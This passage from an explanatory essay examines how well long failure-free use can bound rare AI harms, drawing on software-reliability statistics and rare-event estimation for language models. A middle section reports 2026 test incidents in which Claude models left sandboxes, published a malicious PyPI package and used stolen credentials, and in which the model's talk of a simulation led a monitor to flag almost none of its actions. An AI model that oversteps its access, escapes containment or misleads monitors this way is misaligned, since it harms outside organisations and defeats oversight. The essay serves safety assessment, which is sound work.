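The rule assumes that conversations are independent, but many come from the same person or the same customer's software. Suppose the 250,000 conversations come from 25,000 people with ten each, and either all of a person's conversations contain the harm or none do. The provider has then effectively checked only 25,000 cases, and the bound rises to 0.012%, or 120,000 events in a billion conversations. Real conversations are rarely linked this closely, so the right bound usually lies between this one and the bound for independent conversations.

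Failures cluster in conventional software as well. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that a program may receive a series of similar inputs that all make it fail, or that one failure may corrupt its internal state and cause the next. The paper also reports that in some scenarios a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that the runs are independent, while the successes in a perfect record could be correlated and due to luck.

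Missed cases weaken the bound further. If a classifier catches a share s of the harmful conversations, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (s × n). It doubles to 0.0024% if s is 50%, and rises to 0.012% if s is 10%. A provider that has never found a real case can't use one to measure s, so it has to test the classifier on invented examples, which may be easier to recognise.

### The argument from software reliability

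Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a requirement. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

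t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more, it must already have run for a billion clean hours, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years. To be 95% sure that the next t hours will be clean, an observer must already have seen 19t clean hours.

Finding and fixing a program's faults improves its reliability less and less over time, because the most common faults show up first and leave the rare ones. In one military control system, engineers had to increase total testing time almost twelvefold to make the average time to the next failure 3.6 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to watch the repaired program for a long time before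 they can trust it.

AI providers have far more use to observe than aircraft makers do. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so it reaches three billion in little more than a day. If none of those messages contained a given harm, the rule of three would put the harm's rate below one in a billion. But to know that none did, OpenAI would need to be able to recognise the harm wherever it occurred. Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar change in conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the program that judges the results is reliable. They also wrote that they had not set one numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

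### Adding other kinds of evidence

An assessor can also consider how the developer's earlier products performed, but this adds only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such a record with failure-free operation of the current product gives more confidence than either alone, but not nearly enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

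Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine the evidence more carefully. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor needs a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 and is already 80% confident that it is no more than one in 10,000. In the least favourable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. About 1,730 clean runs would then make the assessor 95% confident that the rate meets the requirement, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. The lower number is justified only if the assessor has good reason for the initial 80% confidence.

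A simple safety mechanism can provide part of the reason to think a system is safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an ordinary access control that keeps it from deleting a customer's backups, whatever the model outputs.

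A company can also release a system in stages, which limits the damage while the system builds a record without serious harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, in which the assessor's conservative forecast determines how far the deployment may expand.

Evidence from one setting loses much of its value in another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a self-driving car completed 1,000 scenarios in winter without failure. These could replace only about 120 scenarios in summer, even though the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. The car's software stayed the same, and the researchers leave software changes to future work. Software changes are the harder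 problem for an AI provider, because it keeps replacing the model.

### What past use leaves out

The clean record is also weak evidence about uses that customers haven't tried. People give agents less autonomy than some models may be able to handle. If a provider lets its agent make bank transfers for the first time, it can't estimate the error rate from a billion harmless chats, because none of them involved a transfer.

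Attackers choose their requests deliberately. If only one wording in a billion gets past a safeguard, ordinary users will almost never hit on it. But an attacker can search for it and post it online, and thousands of people may use it the same day. Within a year, the method behind the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated.

Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, take time to appear. The four ChatGPT models studied by Williams and colleagues were all in use within a period of about eight months. A harm that takes a year to develop could therefore appear after users have moved to another model.

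### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in an alignment assessment.

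In all four cases, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

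These incidents happened in tests, so customer records would not have revealed them. A customer who gave a released model the same exercise would probably not have left a record of such an incident either. Anthropic analysed three incidents in depth and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked them.

The incidents were hard to find even in Anthropic's own files. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had internet access, including those from the January incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity.

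This second search is reassuring, but how a model misbehaves can affect whether a monitor detects it. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as causing no real harm. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about 15 per billion transcripts searched. Anthropic built simulated tests with features similar to those of the incidents to see how newer models would behave. The table shows how often some of the models took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise that they couldn't solve within the rules. The last column covers coding and data tasks that they couldn't complete inside their sandbox, a restricted environment.

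| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate of 15 per billion and the 82% are compatible because an overall rate depends on both how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the model fails in it. A clean record may only mean that the situation is rare. The 82% isn't a forecast for real systems, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

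The table also shows how poorly one model's record predicts another's. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting boundaries, but released the version without them, partly because staff found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because no exercise in them combined the lack of a permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

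Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for break-ins at other companies, but a milder version of the problem could well occur in customers' projects. The last column covers ordinary kinds of work, and customers sometimes ask for things an agent can't do with the access it has. Unauthorised actions also don't depend on a mistaken internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

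### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to produce rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models and compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones.

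| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of appearing in the last column. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge doesn't make mistakes that often, at least on those models' answers.

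Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

and divided the sum of the weights by the total number of answers. Suppose the real model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers from the real model, the researchers would most likely have seen no harmful ones. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

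Using an unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the real model gives harmful answers can fail if the two misbehave differently. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If half of the real model's harmful answers are of a kind the unsafe version almost never writes, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the real model. It starts many answers and periodically shifts effort to those that seem to be heading toward harm.

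These methods estimate the risk of a particular request, but a provider also needs to know the risk of requests it hasn't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p of a harmful answer for each request in a test set and used the ten highest values to forecast p for the worst request in a much larger set. They assume that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 requests has a p of 0.001% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01%, then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.9, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 requests is about 0.28%.

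In one study's tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the study's settings, forecasts were too low 34% of the time. But the researchers drew both sets of requests from the same source, which a provider can't do with future requests.

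*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that the method did worse in a later test on toxic prompts from WildChat, where its forecast was too low for all eleven models. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method's forecasts are normally too high, but they can be too low when the test set contains no example of a rare and especially dangerous kind of request. Providers most need a warning in that case.

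None of these methods would have predicted the 2026 incidents unless someone had first thought of an exercise with an open internet connection. Each run also took 10 to 34 hours, so repeating one even a few hundred times would be expensive.

### What long observation can establish

Observation works well for failures that a provider can recognise quickly and that occur in common uses of the current model. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If OpenAI checked 200,000 replies from a successor and found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000 for the new rate. This would be strong evidence of improvement, provided the grader still recognised the behaviour.

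Long use can show that a system has been very reliable, but it does not rule out a fault that has not yet appeared. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Companies now cite evidence from customer use in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI, for example, cites its forecasts from replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues still consider tests designed to provoke failures crucial for rare risks. Their upper limit for any new kind of misbehaviour, about 0.003% of replies, is cautious. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% if no such misbehaviour were found in 700,000 conversations, but it assumes that an audit would detect even a single case. At 0.003%, a billion replies could still contain 30,000 cases.

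A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can include such a bound. For a catastrophic harm, it also needs evidence that the model can't cause the harm or that something else would prevent it. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Plants that needed greater safety had to add separate protection.

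Two independent barriers that each fail one time in 10,000 would fail together one time in 100 million. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. AI monitors can have this weakness too, as Anthropic found when its monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was a simulation.
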